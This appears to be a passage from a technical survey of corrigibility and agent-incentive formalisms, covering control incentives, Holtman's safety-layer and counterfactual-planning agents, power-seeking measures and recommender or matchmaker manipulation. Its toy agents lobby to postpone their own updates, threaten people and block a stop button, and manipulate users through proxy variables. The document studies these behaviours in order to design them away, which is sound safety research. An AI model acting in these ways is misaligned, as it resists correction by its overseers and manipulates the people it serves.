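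In their example, a firm chooses its inventory after seeing a forecast but before knowing demand. If the wizard fixes the forecast at "highest demand", the firm gains nothing, because a forecast that never varies carries no information. If he makes the forecast follow actual demand, the firm gains as much as it would from knowing demand in advance. To represent such changes, Shachter and Heckerman add a variable for the rule itself, a forerunner of the mechanism nodes in later diagrams.

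They also require the wizard to change the variable directly, without side effects. Their example of what this rules out is the horror story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for wealth and gets it through the death of his son.

*Agent Incentives* turns the idea into a property of SCIMs. In a model with one decision, a variable $X$ has positive value of control if

$$\max_{\pi}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\;<\;\max_{\pi,\,g^X}\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U_{g^X}].$$

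The function $g^X$ is a new rule for $X$ that can use only $X$'s parents in the diagram and $X$'s background variable. $U_{g^X}$ is the utility when this rule replaces the original one. The agent picks the new rule and its own policy together, and the value of control is the right-hand side minus the left. It can't be negative, since the agent could always keep the old rule.

To apply the graphical criterion, one first deletes the arrows into the decision from observations that an optimal policy can ignore. The diagram then admits positive value of control for $X$ if and only if a directed path still runs from $X$ to a utility node. The criterion does not require a path from the decision to $X$.

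Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a system that recommends a daily calorie intake on the basis of a step counter, with the user's fitness as its utility:

- Physical activity affects fitness directly, so the diagram admits positive value of control for it.
- The counter's firmware affects fitness only through the recommendation. The diagram admits positive value of control for the firmware too, because a more accurate counter would allow better recommendations.
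- An estimate of walking distance, calculated from the step count alone, tells the system nothing new. Its arrow into the decision is deleted, no path remains, and control over the estimate would be worthless.

The system cannot influence physical activity or the firmware with its recommendations. Everitt and colleagues therefore called a positive value of control an "intervention incentive". They thought "control incentive" should apply only to variables the agent can influence, because an incentive should help predict behaviour.

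In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) considered even the new name, "intervention incentive", too strong, because a chess program has an intervention incentive to make the other player resign at once even when none of its moves could achieve this. They proposed a "control incentive" that also requires the agent's decision to affect the variable. *Agent Incentives* renamed this the instrumental control incentive and went back to "value of control" for the older concept. Holtman likens S2 to "no control incentive" in the 2020 sense.

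Any diagram that admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ also admits positive value of control for $X$, because the path from the decision through $X$ to utility contains a path from $X$ to utility, which remains when arrows into the decision are deleted. However, some agents with an instrumental control incentive on a variable would not gain utility from being given control of it.

### Three definitions side by side

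| | S2 | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays fixed | The reward function and the rule for the rest of the world | Every function except the one for $X$ | Every function and background factor |
| Varies | The terminal rule, over all possible rules | The rule for $X$, to the agent's advantage | The value of $X$, as another decision would have set it |
| Agent's policy | Optimal for each terminal rule | Optimal for the new rule | Unchanged |
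| Comparison | Optimal actions | Highest attainable utility | Expected utility |

S2 concerns what the agent does, while the other two definitions concern how much utility it gets. An agent could gain a lot from a variable and still act the same way regardless of what drives that variable. S2 also describes a design across many worlds, while the others describe one agent in one world.

The definitions need different amounts of information. S2 and the value of control are defined by comparing complete runs of a model under different rules, which requires only conditional probabilities. The instrumental control incentive is a nested counterfactual, so it generally also requires the structural functions.

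### Four small models

The following four models are constructed examples, not taken from the literature. In each, the agent chooses $D$ without observing anything, and $X$ represents the terminal. Both $D$ and $X$ are 0 or 1. The one-step counterpart of S2 requires the agent's best decision to be the same under every rule for $X$, including rules that make $X$ depend on $D$.

| Model | Rule for $X$ | Utility | S2 | Value of control | Instrumental control incentive on $X$ |
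|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | $X=D$ | $X$ | fails | 0 | present |
| Coin | fair coin | $D+2X$ | fails | 1 | absent |
| Bonus | $X=D$ | $10D+X$ | passes | 0 | present |
| Cancelling | $X=D$ | $D+X$ and $-X$ | passes | 0 | absent |

In the copy model, the agent chooses $D=1$ only because this makes $X$ equal to 1. If it keeps that choice but $X$ takes the value that $D=0$ would have produced, utility falls from 1 to 0, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$. S2 fails because the best choice would be $D=0$ under the rule $X=1-D$. The value of control is still zero, because the agent already gets the highest possible utility and setting $X$ directly would not raise it.

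In the coin model, by contrast, the best choice is $D=1$, which gives 2 on average. An intervention that set $X$ to 1 would raise this to 3, but the agent can't influence the coin, so it has no instrumental control incentive.

S2 still fails in the coin model. Under the rule $X=1-D$, utility becomes $2-D$ and the best choice is $D=0$. This rule adds an arrow from $D$ to $X$ that the model's diagram doesn't have. The coin model would pass if S2 considered only rules that fit the diagram, as the value of control does, because $D=1$ is best whenever $X$ doesn't depend on $D$. S2 therefore tests how the agent would behave with powers it may not have. This suits designers who can't be sure how much influence an agent will gain over its terminal, but it is too strict for predicting an agent's behaviour in a world they already understand.

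In the bonus model, the definitions disagree in another way. Keeping $D=1$ while $X$ takes the value it would have had under $D=0$ lowers utility from 11 to 10, so the instrumental control incentive is present. But whatever the rule for $X$, $D=1$ gives a utility of at least 10 and $D=0$ at most 1, so the agent always chooses $D=1$ and passes S2. It benefits from its influence on $X$, but the benefit is too small to affect its choice.

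If $U=\tfrac12 D+X$ instead, the diagram is the same but the agent fails S2. Under $X=1-D$, choosing $D=0$ gives $U=1$, while choosing $D=1$ gives only $U=\tfrac12$. Whether an agent passes S2 can thus depend on the relative size of two effects, which the arrows don't show.

This weakness matters less for a terminal like Holtman's, because the stakes can be much larger. If people might upload a sufficiently generous payload, there is a terminal rule that delivers it in exchange for an action the baseline agent would otherwise avoid. The baseline agent would then take that action and fail S2.

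An instrumental control incentive can be present even when the agent's effect on $X$ lowers its utility. If we change one sign in the bonus model, so that $U=10D-X$, the agent still chooses $D=1$, but replacing $X$ with the value it would have had under $D=0$ now raises utility from 9 to 10. The definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ, so it doesn't distinguish an agent that benefits from its effect on $X$ from one that merely tolerates it. The value of control, which was zero in the original bonus model, is now 1.

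The cancelling model is a small version of the safety-layer agent, with $-X$ as the balancing term. The two utilities add up to $D$, so $D=1$ is best under every rule for $X$ and gives a total utility of 1 whatever value $X$ takes. The agent passes S2, the value of control is zero and there is no instrumental control incentive. But two directed paths still run from $D$ through $X$ to utility, and every arrow on them represents a real effect. The path criterion therefore returns "admits" even though the agent is indifferent to $X$ under all three definitions.

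Merging the two utility nodes would repair this particular diagram, because the merged node would have the formula $U=D$ and need no arrow from $X$. The same repair doesn't work for the factory, where an update leaves the safety-layer agent's total unchanged only if the agent then switches from petrol to electric cars. For any fixed output of cars, the total still depends on the payload, so the arrow from the terminal's signals has to stay.

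### S2 as an intervention on several nodes

Holtman remarks that S2 can also be expressed in Pearl's terms, by comparing the agent's actions in two sub-models, each created by intervening on several nodes. In the three-step diagram, the terminal rule determines $IP_1$, $IP_2$ and $IP_3$. Replacing the functions of all three nodes with one terminal rule gives the first sub-model, and replacing them with another rule gives the second. S2 requires the optimal choices at $A_0$, $A_1$ and $A_2$ to be the same in both sub-models for every state the agent might observe.

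The diagram suits this purpose in one respect. At each step, the terminal's signals and the rest of the world have separate background variables and no arrow between them. Given the present state and action, they are therefore independent, as the product of $P^I$ and $P^X$ requires. Holtman left the exact mapping for later work, and a full translation would need several more things:

- **Soft interventions.** Setting the signals to constants isn't enough, because S2 also covers terminals that respond to people and to the agent. The new rules may change only the $i$ part of each node. The $p$ part has to remain an accurate copy, or C1 would fail.
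- **A new optimal policy in each sub-model.** An ordinary intervention leaves the policy as it was. The translation needs to find the best policy again after each intervention, as the value of control already does, and it needs a fixed way of breaking ties. Otherwise an agent with two equally good actions might appear to violate S2 by picking a different one in each sub-model.
- **Every state.** S2 applies even to states that never occur under the optimal policy. Maximising expected utility in a SCIM places no constraint on choices in such states, so the translation would have to treat each state as a possible starting point.
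- **An unchanged reward function.** The balancing term contains optimal values, which depend on the transition probabilities. A new terminal rule could therefore alter the formulas in the utility nodes too, and the intervention would no longer be confined to the terminal. C2 prevents this, because it makes $V^*_p$ and $V^*_i$ the same under every terminal rule.

The result would be a statement about SCIMs that one could not check from the arrows alone, because the bonus diagram fits both $10D+X$, which passes S2, and $\tfrac12D+X$, which fails. At best, a graphical criterion could identify diagrams on which failure is impossible.

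### Decision processes with causal structure

A translation would be simpler if the decision process included its causal structure from the start, and several works from 2026 combine the two. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* writes a standard MDP as a structural causal model and assumes that the same functions apply at every step. Replacing the terminal's function once therefore changes it at every step, which is the intervention on several nodes that S2 needs.

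*Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) uses CIDs for decision processes in which the agent sees only part of the state. The transition function splits into smaller functions that each involve only some of the state's variables. Holtman separates the terminal from the rest of the world in the same way. The paper's CIDs have a joint probability distribution instead of structural functions, so one could state S2 and the value of control in them but not, in general, the instrumental control incentive.

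The structural causal decision process, introduced in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, fits the factory most closely. It consists of a causal model of a single period, a discount variable, and a list that matches each variable at the start of a period with one at the end. For the factory, $i$, $p$ and $x$ would match $i'$, $p'$ and $x'$. C1 would be the equation $p'=i$, and C2 would be the absence of arrows from $i$ and $p$ into $x'$. One would test S2 by replacing the function for $i'$ and solving the process again.

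The formalism doesn't assume that an agent remembers everything it has observed, so one could also use it to study the question for agents with poor memories. Its main graphical condition identifies models whose later part can be solved first, which saves computation, but it has no direct bearing on what an agent wants to influence.

All of these models require transition probabilities, which people often don't know exactly. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) uses interval MDPs, which give each transition probability a lower and an upper bound. S2 handles uncertainty less evenly, since the terminal rule can be anything but the rest of the world must behave identically in both comparisons.

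### Power as an average over goals

Alexander Turner and co-authors also start from an MDP, but their measure doesn't refer to any particular agent's goals. In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), they define the power of a state $s$ as the average, over many possible reward functions $R$, of what an optimal agent could obtain from there:

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

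$\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent receives the present state's reward whatever it does next. The fraction in front keeps the result on the same scale for different discount factors. A state has high power if an agent with almost any goal could do well from it. Turner and co-authors prove that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to move towards such states, for example by avoiding shutdown.

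We can compare the small models on this measure by giving each of the four combinations of $D$ and $X$ an independent random reward, uniform between 0 and 1, and ignoring the scaling factor. When $X$ copies $D$, the agent chooses between two certain outcomes and gets $2/3$ on average. When $X$ is a fair coin, it chooses between two lotteries and gets about 0.62. If it could set $D$ and $X$ separately, it would choose among four outcomes and get 0.8. The measure therefore reflects how useful influence over $X$ is to an agent with a typical goal.

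But the copy, bonus and cancelling models all have a power of $2/3$, because $X$ copies $D$ in each of them. The calculation doesn't use their utility formulas, which make one agent depend on $X$ and another indifferent to it. The baseline agent, the safety-layer agent and the agent with the reversed subtraction also share the same states, actions and transition probabilities, so each state of the factory has the same power for all three, even though the last agent has twice as much to gain from preventing an update.

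Power can distinguish a factory with working machinery from one whose machinery has broken down, or a world where lobbying works from one where it doesn't. It is most useful when nobody knows what an agent's reward function will be, although the result depends on which reward functions one considers likely. To take a particular agent's formula into account, one could put all the probability on its reward function. Apart from the scaling and the subtracted reward, the measure would then be that agent's optimal value, which in the three-step example with lobbying is 44.1 for the baseline agent and 54.2 for the safety-layer agent. Although these values differ, one can't tell from them which agent lobbies.

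## Giving the agent a second diagram for planning

In the second half of 2019, Holtman began looking for a causal influence diagram that would show how a balancing term works. This was much harder than expected, and several notations failed. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) instead presents a design without a balancing term and describes the agent with two diagrams.

### The learning world and the planning world

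The first diagram shows the learning world, where the agent acts and learns. At each step it has nodes for the state of the agent's surroundings, the agent's action and a record of everything the agent has observed. Each step adds the old state, the action and the new state to the record. A learning system turns the record into a prediction function, which estimates how likely each next state is for a given state and action.

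The utility nodes belong in the second diagram, the planning world, and the learning world needs none. The planning world is a causal influence diagram of an imagined future that starts from the agent's present state and unfolds according to the prediction function. The agent finds the policy that gets the most utility in the planning world and takes that policy's first action in the learning world. At the next step, it repeats this with a new planning world based on the new state.

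A factual planner has a planning world that is as accurate as its learning allows. The designers of a counterfactual planner make the planning world wrong on purpose. They might make it end after ten steps, although the agent will keep acting for much longer. The agent then has no reason to start a project that brings rewards only after the tenth step.

### One reward formula and two planning diagrams

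Holtman uses this method to build two agents with an input terminal. The learning world's state now consists of $I_t$, the payload signal inside the agent's computer, and $X_t$, the rest of the world, which includes the people and the physical terminal. It no longer includes the signal for the previous payload, because only the balancing term used it. Both agents use the baseline agent's reward formula, so the payload signal at each step scores the change in the world during that step.

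The factual agent's planning diagram copies the arrows of the learning world and adds reward nodes. An action can change the next signal, which helps determine the next reward, so $A_0\to I_1\to R_1$ is a directed path. Holtman shows the danger of this path with an agent whose payload counts new paperclips. The agent can either make ten paperclips or upload a payload that returns $10^{10000}$ at every step whatever happens, and it chooses the upload. Even if people guarded the terminal and the agent had only a 1% chance of overpowering them, fighting them would have an expected reward of about $10^{9998}$.

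To get the counterfactual agent, Holtman edits this planning diagram in two ways:

1. Wherever a later signal $I_1, I_2, \dots$ could affect a reward, the arrow now starts at $I_0$, the signal at the moment of planning. The present payload therefore scores every step of the imagined future.
2. The arrows from the signals to the decisions disappear. Otherwise a path such as $A_0\to I_1\to A_1\to X_2\to R_1$ would remain, on which the agent reads a new payload and acts differently.

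After these edits, no later signal leads to a reward. The designers can even leave $I_1, I_2, \dots$ out of the planning world, along with the part of the learning system that predicts them.

| First action | Reward at step 0, either agent | Reward at step 1, factual planning world | Reward at step 1, counterfactual planning world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make paperclips | 10 | at most 10 | at most 10 |
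| Upload the generous payload | 0 | $10^{10000}$ | at most 10 |

In the counterfactual planning world, the agent would lose ten paperclips by uploading and gain nothing, so it makes paperclips. Unlike the two factory agents, these agents have the same reward formula but different planning diagrams.

### From a balancing payment to a missing path

Holtman states that the counterfactual agent behaves exactly like the safety-layer agent. The three-step factory shows how this works. Suppose that a factual and a counterfactual agent have both learned its mechanics perfectly, including that lobbying at the first step postpones the update by one step. With a discount factor of 0.9, their planning worlds give these totals:

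| First action | Factual agent's forecast | Counterfactual agent's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Build ten petrol cars | 37.1 | 54.2 |
| Build nine and lobby | 44.1 | 52.2 |

The factual agent lobbies, as the baseline agent did. The counterfactual agent doesn't, and its two forecasts are the totals that the safety-layer agent received for the same actions. But the forecast of 54.2 is false, because the update arrives after the first step, the next planning world starts from the new payload, and the agent switches to electric cars. Its cars earn 37.1 when scored by the payloads in force. The difference of 17.1 equals the discounted balancing payment to the safety-layer agent. That agent foresees the loss and receives compensation for it, while the counterfactual agent leaves the loss out of its forecast and needs no compensation.

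The match is general because the counterfactual planning diagram depicts the world that safety property S1 refers to, in which the present payload stays in force forever. The match is exact only if both agents make the same predictions about the rest of the world and the signals do not affect that world directly, as condition C2 requires.

The counterfactual planning world doesn't contain the two effects that cancel in the safety-layer agent. The path criterion is sound, so a missing path rules out an instrumental control incentive on $I_1$ for any payload and any factory. Mistakes are also easier to find, because forgetting to reroute an arrow leaves a visible path in the diagram, while reversing the subtraction in a balancing term doesn't change the diagram at all.

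Holtman also defines indifference separately for planning worlds. The agent is indifferent to a node if the planning world's expected utility stays the same whatever rule sets that node. This is stricter than S2. In the bonus model, where $U=10D+X$, the agent passes S2 but is not indifferent to $X$, because its utility is 11 or 10 depending on $X$. A missing path guarantees indifference, but the safety-layer agent is indifferent to the terminal's signals even though a path exists.

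### Direct and indirect incentives

The missing path concerns only the signal, so an agent that makes paperclips might still melt down the terminal itself for scrap metal. Holtman proposes installing the terminal far from the factory and keeping a cheaper supply of metal and spare parts nearby. The builders have to make these changes in the learning world and rely on the learning system to reproduce them in the planning world.

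Holtman uses a related design, an agent with an emergency stop button, to distinguish direct from indirect incentives. Pressing the button stops the agent for good in the learning world, but in the planning world the agent keeps running, so pressing it never reduces the agent's reward. This removes the agent's direct incentive to protect itself from the button. An indirect incentive can remain, because the agent might get more paperclips by threatening people until they help. The people in its planning world believe that the button works, so a threat is more likely to succeed if the agent first blocks their access to it.

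The plan works without an arrow from the button to the agent's operation because it acts through people's beliefs and fears, which are all inside the node for the state of the world. A diagram with one node for everything outside the agent's computer can show that the designers have removed the direct incentive, but it can't show which indirect ones remain. The lobbying that remained in Holtman's second toy world also came from the reactions of people in an imagined future.

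### The cost of planning in a false world

The counterfactual agent ignores updates that it could have predicted. The safety-layer agent has the same "bureaucratic blindness", and Holtman's simulations of that agent apply here too. Armstrong and O'Rourke had earlier listed "effective disbelief" among the aims of indifference methods, meaning that an agent behaves as if some event could never happen. Holtman compares this to project management, where teams often list cancellation of the project as a risk and then declare that risk out of scope. Such a team doesn't lobby senior managers to keep the project alive, but it also doesn't prepare for a change of plan.

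In Holtman's investment simulation, the extra machinery raises output from 10 to 16 petrol cars per step. The run lasts 15 steps, and without lobbying the update comes after step 6. The baseline agent, with a lobbying power of 0.2, delays the update until after step 8.

| Step at which the chance comes | Baseline agent | Safety-layer agent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | invests, uses the machinery for 5 steps | invests, uses it for 3 steps |
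| 4 | invests, uses it for 4 steps | invests, uses it for 2 steps |
| 5 | invests, uses it for 3 steps | invests, uses it for 1 step |
| 6 | doesn't invest | invests, never uses it |
| 7 or 8 | doesn't invest | doesn't invest |

Investing loses 20 petrol cars at first and then adds 12 a step. With a discount factor of 0.9, two steps of extra output bring in $10.8+9.7=20.5$, just enough to make up for the loss. The safety-layer agent loses by investing at either step 5 or step 6, because by step 7 the electric payload is in force and the agent has no use for petrol machinery. In both cases its plan assumes many more steps of petrol cars, which would make the investment worthwhile.

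The maintenance simulation has the opposite problem. The machinery for electric cars breaks beyond repair at step 10 unless the agent stops production at step 3 to service it.

| Agent | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline, lobbying power 0.2 | 2 steps of petrol cars, maintenance, 2 of petrol cars, 1 of lobbying, 1 of petrol cars | electric cars to the end |
| Safety-layer | 6 steps of petrol cars | 3 steps of electric cars, then nothing |
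| Safety-layer with a penalty term | 2 steps of petrol cars, maintenance, 3 of petrol cars | electric cars to the end |

After the breakdown, the safety-layer agent could still build petrol cars, but the new payload subtracts 2 per car, so it does best by staying idle. The baseline agent lobbies, but it also looks after the machinery that people will want.

The penalty term in the last row belongs to the initial payload. Write $R_P$ for the petrol payload and $R_E$ for the electric one. The amended payload is

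$$R_{PM}(x,x')=R_P(x,x')-\begin{cases}10000 & \text{if } V^*_{R_E}(R_E\,R_E\,x)<5\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The condition concerns the most that an agent could earn from $x$ if the electric payload were already in force. With working machinery, the agent can earn 10 from a single step of making electric cars. Without it, the agent can earn nothing, and the penalty applies at every step. The remedy works because the agent plans at step 3 as though the petrol payload, with its penalty, will still apply at step 10, so it gives up one step of production to avoid a much larger loss. Holtman, who had introduced this kind of penalty in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, points out that the penalty creates no new reason to lobby, because its size doesn't depend on when people intervene.

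This penalty protects only the ability to make electric cars. If people later wanted paperclips, the agent might have let the necessary tools decay. Holtman therefore proposes a sum of penalties, one for each payload in a long and varied list. People can adjust the list through the terminal, but they still have to think of the abilities they may need before the agent loses them.

Sub-agents that the agent builds are a harder case. An agent that plans as if nobody will ever stop or redirect it has no reason to build sub-agents that people can stop or redirect. Holtman expects that any sub-agents an agent with a stop button builds would probably lack its safety mechanisms, and he calls the general problem of stopping sub-agents unsolved. Penalties for lost flexibility might help, since they favour sub-agents that the agent itself can easily retarget.

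### Finding a planning diagram for an existing agent

The second diagram is an improvement for someone designing a new agent. Holtman turns the method into a procedure in which the designer draws the planning world, finds every path to reward through the node in question, deletes or reroutes arrows until no such path is left, and defines the agent by the resulting diagram. The procedure can always produce indifference, because the designer can delete all the utility nodes if necessary, but an agent without utility nodes has no goal. The designer therefore has to remove the unwanted paths while keeping the agent useful.

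The method assumes that the agent has a planning world its designers can edit. An agent that learns its behaviour directly from reward, without a model of the world, doesn't have one. In theory, designers could train such an agent by rewarding it for choosing the actions a counterfactual planner would choose, but Holtman warns that the training might take impractically long. Hudson says that a rival method, which transforms an agent's goal so that the agent accepts updates, has the advantage of working without a model.

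The second diagram also doesn't help much with an agent that someone else has built. The factual and counterfactual agents have the same learning-world diagram, and Holtman concedes that indifference will generally not show up there as a missing path. One could add utility nodes that give the agent a reward of 1 whenever it follows its policy, but any policy is optimal under a reward defined this way, so the nodes can't be used to infer the agent's incentives.

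There is also no procedure for turning a reward formula with a balancing term into a planning diagram. The same single diagram fits the baseline agent, the safety-layer agent and the agent with the reversed subtraction, so an analyst still has to work through the formulas to tell them apart. Holtman could pair the safety-layer agent with the counterfactual planning diagram because a proof of S1 based on those formulas already existed.

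## Removing an arrow without removing the manipulation

Holtman's counterfactual agent has no incentive to influence the terminal's later signals because no path in its planning diagram leads through them to a reward. Carey and colleagues had already proposed a similar change to a recommender, to remove its incentive to change users' opinions. The new diagram has no path through those opinions to a reward, but the new recommender may still choose the same posts as the original and leave users with the same opinions as the original would.

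### Predicting clicks from the original opinions

An ordinary recommender can gain from changing users' opinions because its posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks. Designers can do little about the effect of posts, but they choose the reward. Carey and colleagues therefore suggest rewarding the system for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions, instead of for real clicks. In the new diagram, posts still affect opinion, but no arrow leads from the changed opinion to the reward, so the path criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on opinion.

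Carey later made the target more precise by crediting the recommender for the clicks users would give if they held the opinions they would have after seeing "inert" posts, which don't change anyone's preferences. If neutral posts count as inert, the persuasion and bait models show what the redesign achieves.

| | Persuasion model | Bait model |
|---|---|---|
| Users polarised before the redesign | 90% | 90% |
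| Redesigned reward for neutral posts | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| Redesigned reward for polarising posts | 9.5 | 16 |
| Choice after the redesign | neutral | polarising |
| Users polarised after the redesign | 10% | 90% |

In the persuasion model, the redesign works as intended. In the bait model it changes only the diagram, because users click on lurid headlines whatever they believe. The polarisation is still a side effect, as it was before the redesign.

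In Holtman's example of the benefit, a recommender lines up five posts, and the user reaches each one by clicking a link at the bottom of the one before. A link to a post about cats has a 50% chance of a click. A link to a first panda post has only a 40% chance, but a user who reads it becomes so fond of pandas that they click every later panda link. Five panda posts therefore get 2 clicks on average, compared with 0.97 for five cat posts. The redesigned recommender ignores the change of taste, expects only 0.66 clicks from the panda posts, and chooses the cat posts. Holtman describes this as a kind of myopia, in which the system invests less in changing people than it would need to get the most clicks. The redesign offers no protection if every available post changes opinions, since the recommender has to show one of them.

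The prediction must also leave out the effect of changed opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest a prediction model that treats posts as independent of one another, or one trained on users who each saw a single post. Holtman objects that posts aren't independent in practice, and that showing one post per user would leave very little training data. The recommender would also need an accurate model of each person's original opinions, which is hard to get from clicks alone. Carey acknowledges that no experiment can directly observe hypothetical clicks, but cites work by Carroll and co-authors on inferring them from gradual shifts in a user's behaviour, under certain assumptions.

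Carey and colleagues also warned that the lack of an incentive on one variable has practical meaning only if no other variable acts as a "proxy" for it. Otherwise, an incentive on the proxy might lead to the same decisions.

### The game matchmaker

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman developed the problem of proxies into a detailed objection. In their example, an AI system chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game to maximise what those players spend. It can manipulate a beginner by matching them with a skilled opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The beginner loses, concludes that the weapon decided the match, and buys one.

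The match can change the player's ranking of the items, $R$, which was originally $r_0$, and the player's knowledge of how to play, $K$. Both can affect spending. The designers apply the same redesign as before, so the matchmaker maximises the spending it would predict if the player still had ranking $r_0$.

In the first case, the shop sells a wooden spoon, a longsword and a flashy, more expensive sword that is no better than the longsword. Beginners start out knowing this. An opponent with a longsword doesn't change the player's ranking, so the player buys the cheaper sword. An opponent with the flashy sword makes the player overrate it and buy it. The player learns from either match that swords are useful, so $K$ is the same in both. With the ranking reset to $r_0$, the matchmaker predicts a longsword purchase from either match, so it no longer has a reason to prefer the manipulative match,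 but it has no reason to avoid it either.

The second case replaces the flashy sword with a flashy mace. The mace is as good as the longsword, but players use it differently, so someone who loses to a mace also starts to learn mace fighting. The match now changes the ranking and the knowledge together. The matchmaker encounters players who know swords and have the original ranking, and players who know maces and overrate the mace. The redesign requires it to predict the spending of a player who has learned about maces but kept the original ranking, and it never encounters such a player.

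Suppose that the longsword costs 5 coins and the mace 20. Two models of spending then fit all the data:

| Learned model | Longsword match, observed | Mace match, observed | Mace match with ranking $r_0$, never observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending depends on ranking | 5 | 20 | 5 |
| Spending depends on knowledge | 5 | 20 | 20 |

A matchmaker with the ranking model expects 5 coins from either match, so it chooses the longsword if mace opponents are even slightly harder to find. A matchmaker with the knowledge model still chooses the mace, as it did before the redesign, because it never used the ranking in its predictions.

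The path criterion is still sound, because the theorem concerns the model that the agent optimises, and in the knowledge model the ranking has no effect on spending. If players do buy maces because they know how to use them, the changed ranking is a side effect. But they may buy maces because they overrate them. The matchmaker then makes its money through the change that its designers wanted it to ignore, and the diagram doesn't show this because it represents the matchmaker's mistaken model.

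More data would help only if some players showed one change without the other. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who doesn't notice how powerful the weapons are, so the ranking stays at $r_0$, but who buys the mace for its looks. If such players are the only examples, the matchmaker will base its plans for every player on a few unusual ones. Designers could try to create the missing cases, for instance with a tutorial that teaches mace fighting without making the mace look special, but they would first have to realise that knowledge was a proxy for the ranking.

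Armstrong and Gorman expect trouble whenever the two variables have mutual information, meaning that knowing one helps to predict the other. The kinds of knowledge that follow manipulative matches also tend to accompany high spending, and resetting the ranking generally weakens this correlation without removing it. They see less of a problem with Armstrong's earlier indifference method, in which the agent assumes a fixed outcome for a random future event. Nothing the agent does or sees now carries information about that event, so nothing can serve as a proxy for it.

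Tom Everitt, one of the designers of the recommender, agreed that a variable without a control incentive isn't safe from the agent's influence, especially when the variable and the utility are statistically dependent. A control incentive covers only what an agent would influence as a subgoal, so Everitt and co-authors added the word "instrumental" to the name to separate control as a means from control as a side effect. Armstrong answered that the danger went beyond side effects, because with mutual information an agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. The mace case supports Armstrong, because the knowledge model selects the match that distorts a player's ranking most profitably, whereas an ordinary side effect needn't push the ranking in a profitable direction.

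Holtman thought the example's diagram was oddly drawn because it has no direct arrow from the match to spending, which implies that the match affects spending only through ranking and knowledge. But an opponent might also steal the player's possessions, and the player would have to buy replacements. Holtman restored this arrow and added another between knowledge and ranking. The designers can then treat knowledge the same way as ranking, so that the matchmaker predicts spending as if neither had changed. In the mace case, both learned models would then predict 5 coins from either match.

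This repair requires the designers to identify each proxy and give it a node. It also removes the matchmaker's reason to teach players anything useful. Holtman points out that treating each further channel this way weakens the system's ability to maximise spending, and that picking opponents at random would be a simpler way to achieve the same result. For the same reason, Holtman prefers to say that such designs "suppress" an incentive instead of removing it.

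### Lobbying without an incentive on the terminal

Holtman's safety layer leaves a similar gap. In the second toy world, where people attack the factory if it makes petrol cars for three steps after an update, the agent with this layer satisfies S2 but still sometimes lobbies.

The attack leaves the electric machinery intact, and lobbying can postpone it as well as the update. Holtman simulated optimal behaviour at eleven levels of lobbying power $L$:

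| Lobbying power $L$ | Does the safety-layer agent lobby before the update? |
|---|---|
| 0, 0.2, 0.3 | no |
| 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | yes |
| 1, 2, 5 | no |

At $L=0.4$, for example, the agent builds petrol cars for four steps and lobbies for four, so the update comes after the eighth action instead of the sixth.

The agent lobbies because its balancing payment depends on an imagined future in which it ignores the update and people attack. After that attack it would earn only 10 a step from electric cars instead of 20 from petrol cars, so delaying the imagined attack raises the payment.

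Lobbying power matters because the agent could also lobby inside the imagined future, after the update. Without any lobbying, the attack comes after step 9 of 25. An agent with $L=1$ delays the attack by a full step each time it lobbies, so after the update it can postpone the attack until the end of the run. Discounting makes cars lost later count for less, and the agent has no need to lobby earlier. With $L=0.5$, lobbying at every step after the update postpones the attack only to step 12, and with $L=0.8$ only to step 21, so extra lobbying before the update is worth the lost cars. With $L$ at 0.3 or below, early lobbying delays the attack too little to make up for the lost cars.

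S2 allows this because the attack doesn't come through the terminal. Holtman finds it encouraging that the lobbying disappears in the most powerful agents, and accepts the remaining gap because nobody can build a sensor that reliably detects unwanted manipulation the way a camera might detect a broken vase.

### Influence as a means and as a side effect

To cover both kinds of influence, Carey and co-authors defined the impact incentive, which compares what happens to a variable $W$ under an optimal policy $\pi$ with what would happen under a baseline policy $\pi'$. A distance function $\delta$ measures the difference for the same background factors. There is an incentive to impact $W$ if every optimal policy satisfies

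$$\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(W^{\pi},W^{\pi'})\big]>c$$

for a chosen threshold $c>0$. A diagram admits the incentive if and only if the decision has a directed path to $W$ and a directed path to some utility node. Unlike in the criterion for an instrumental control incentive, the path to utility need not pass through $W$.

The redesigned recommender's diagram therefore still allows an impact incentive on opinion. With neutral posts as the baseline, the recommender has this incentive in the bait model, where it still polarises people, but not in the persuasion model, where it now does exactly what the baseline does. The broader concept therefore covers side effects, but as with the narrower one, whether the influence occurs depends on the formulas.

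The distance is also hard to measure. Let it be 1 if a user's opinion differs from the baseline and 0 otherwise. In the population of followers and contrarians, every user's opinion after polarising posts is the opposite of their opinion after neutral posts, so the expected distance is 1. In the other population, where 80% follow the posts and the rest never change, it is 0.8. Experiments can't distinguish these populations. Carey suggests comparing the two distributions of opinions instead, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is 1.76 for both populations and requires only experimental data, but it doesn't measure how many individuals changed opinion.

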